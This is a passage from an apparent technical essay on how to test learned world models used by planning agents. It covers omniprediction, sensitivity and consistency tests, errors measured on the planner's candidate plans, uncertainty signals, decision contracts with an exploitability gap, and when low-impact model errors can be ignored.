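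Later work on *omniprediction* compares the predictor with other models. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a single predictor that users can adapt to their own loss functions afterwards. The adapted predictions do about as well as the best model in a fixed comparison class, for any convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly (*Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, 2023). The original method requires *multicalibration*, which means that the predictions are right on average within many overlapping groups as well as overall.

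In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) give a more direct algorithm for omniprediction and prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve, so omniprediction methods that rely on multicalibration need more data than necessary. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the omniprediction guarantee to losses measured within overlapping subgroups. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that a simple method from 1955 can adjust an existing predictor for many losses at once, but compares it only with other adjustments that never reverse the order of the predictions. Recent results such as *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) still assume yes-or-no outcomes and bounded losses.

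A planning agent doesn't fit this setting well. A patient has the same condition whichever treatment the hospital chooses, but the vacuum's next state depends on its action. The vacuum's model would have to be calibrated separately for each action, which requires data on actions it usually rejects. The agent's choices also determine which states it meets next, so the population of states changes whenever the policy does.

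### Changing a prediction to see whether the action changes

A sensitivity test is often the easiest check. The developer changes one of the model's predictions, reruns the planner, and sees whether the agent chooses differently. The vacuum's decision on a low battery looks safe by this test, because only a large error in the predicted chance of running out of charge would change it.

But two errors that each pass this test can still do harm together. The vacuum docks on a low battery as long as the chance of running flat times the penalty is above about 0.42. It still docks if the model's penalty is 1 instead of 4, or if the model's chance of running flat is 0.4 instead of 0.5. With both errors the product is 0.4, so the vacuum cleans instead.

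An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, change the agent's camera image instead, for example by blurring it. They run the model from the clean and the altered image with the same actions and measure how far apart the predictions end up. Suppose the planner scores plans by squared distance to the goal, and a change in the image moves the predicted endpoint of a plan by r. If the endpoint was at distance d from the goal before the change and d′ after it, the plan's score changes by at most

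$$b=r\,(d+d')$$

The best plan stays best if it leads every other plan by more than the sum of their two error bounds. For example, if the best plan ends 2 from the goal and the next ends 3 away, their scores, which are squared distances, are 4 and 9. Moving each endpoint by 0.3 can't reverse their ranking, but moving each by 0.6 can.

The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that leaves out a wall may pass by producing the same bad plan from a clean image and a blurred one. A model that describes every situation identically would score perfectly, so An and colleagues also check that the model describes different states differently. Even with this check, the test covers only the changes that somebody chose to make.

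### Measuring errors where the planner looks

Random tests rarely touched the cart's wall, so it makes sense to test the plans the planner considers. *pico-WAM* (2026) does this by running the planner's candidates in a simulator. In one example, two models each chose a 12-step plan from the same 256 candidates. Neither plan moved the block, and one scored better in the simulator only because the agent ended up closer to the block.

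Averaging over the planner's candidates can still hide the error that matters. *World Action Planner* (2026) points out that a video model can be right almost everywhere and still predict one contact that never happens, which is enough to reverse a comparison between plans. The test also needs a simulator that can repeatedly return to the same state, because a real robot can carry out only one plan from each situation. The set of plans to test also changes whenever the developer retrains the model or alters the planner.

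The choice of error measure matters too. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, tested five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the half-cheetah running task. The rollout error in the table compares the model's five-step predictions with the real outcomes across many features of the latent state, as well as reward and value:

| Parameters | Return | Rollout error | Reward error | Value error |
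|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.66 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.80 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.70 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.78 |

The rank correlation with return was −0.90 for rollout error, −0.30 for reward error and −0.10 for value error. Vakalis concludes that checking only rewards and values can miss a failure that matters for planning, and recommends reporting rollout error alongside reward and value errors.

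The evidence for this is weak. The largest model had the worst reward and value errors as well as the worst rollout error, so those checks gave some warning. Dividing the reward and value errors by the natural spread of their targets also recovers the order of the returns. There are only five models, and all did poorly on this task, whereas the largest earned roughly 800 to 930 on two other tasks.

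### Predicting where a model will be wrong

Some signals can warn of errors without any real outcomes to compare with. Hansen and Wang tested three on their video model:

- **Round-trip error.** They turn a predicted latent state into an image and back again, and measure how much it changes.
- **Instability.** The model produces each prediction in several steps, and they measure how much the prediction is still moving in the later ones.
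- **Disagreement between samples.** They generate the prediction several times from different random noise and measure the spread.

Each signal is divided by the amount of movement in the scene, because all three rise when a lot is happening. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80.

The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang had an agent seek out situations with a high round-trip error in ten unfamiliar tasks, then trained the model further on the results. The table compares this with other sources of data, using 50 recordings per task from each. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and prediction quality is the gain over simply repeating the last image:

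| Source of new data | Prediction quality (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 |
| Seeking out likely errors | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert agents | 2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 |

Compared with expert data, human play gave much better predictions but the same planning score, while random actions gave almost the same prediction quality but a much lower planning score. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise. Still, the signals track how wrong the images are, which the table suggests is a poor guide to how well the agent will plan. They may also miss a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

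### Testing for a declared use

Yu and colleagues argue that you have to specify what a model is for before you can judge whether it is good enough. They propose a *decision contract* that states the tasks, the policies, the form the actions take, how far ahead the model must predict, and the model's intended use, such as planning or comparing policies. The developer then tests the model with four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, fixed policies of varying quality, policies that visit unfamiliar situations, and policies optimised inside the model.

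The last group can reveal model exploitation. Yu and colleagues measure it with the *exploitability gap*, which is the value the model predicts for an optimised policy minus the value the policy really earns. A large gap would have exposed the cart's missing wall. They surveyed roughly forty papers on using world models for decisions and found essentially none that reported this gap.

The gap isn't the same as regret, though. A planner choosing among 1,000 plans, each worth 10, may expect its choice to be worth 13.2, which gives a gap of 3.2 even though no better plan exists. A model that badly underrates the best plan can cause regret with a gap of zero, because the agent never tries that plan.

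Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of tests is impractical on real robots. As a minimum, they suggest trying different actions from matched starting positions, comparing three to five policies of clearly different quality, and carrying out the plans that the model rates highest. Even passing the full set supports using the model only for the purpose described in the contract.

### When to examine and when to ignore

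The main reason to ignore low-impact errors is that testing and model capacity are limited. Random tests can take more than a thousand runs to find one missing wall, and a model of a real environment can get many other details wrong, most of which may never affect a decision. A model with limited capacity also has to be inaccurate somewhere, so correcting a harmless error can make a harmful one worse.

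An agent can learn some details from experience, without a separate check. Suppose it faces the second row of the payoff table 1,000 times, and the detail is either true every time or false every time. If the agent sees each payoff, it will switch to A after the first failure, so a check at the start is still worth only 0.05. If it learns the payoffs only at the end, the check is worth 50. If a failure loses 1,000, even the first one is a disaster, so learning from experience can't replace checking.

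The case for caution is that an error is harmless only for a particular task, planner and environment. The gridworld's colour began to matter when the task changed, and MR.Q's value errors began to matter when Chang and colleagues added a planner. Even moving the goal can make an error matter. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the model with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three for distant goals.

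A developer who decides to ignore an error should record the conditions that made it harmless and reconsider the decision when one of them changes. This includes changes that seem like improvements, such as giving the planner more time to search.
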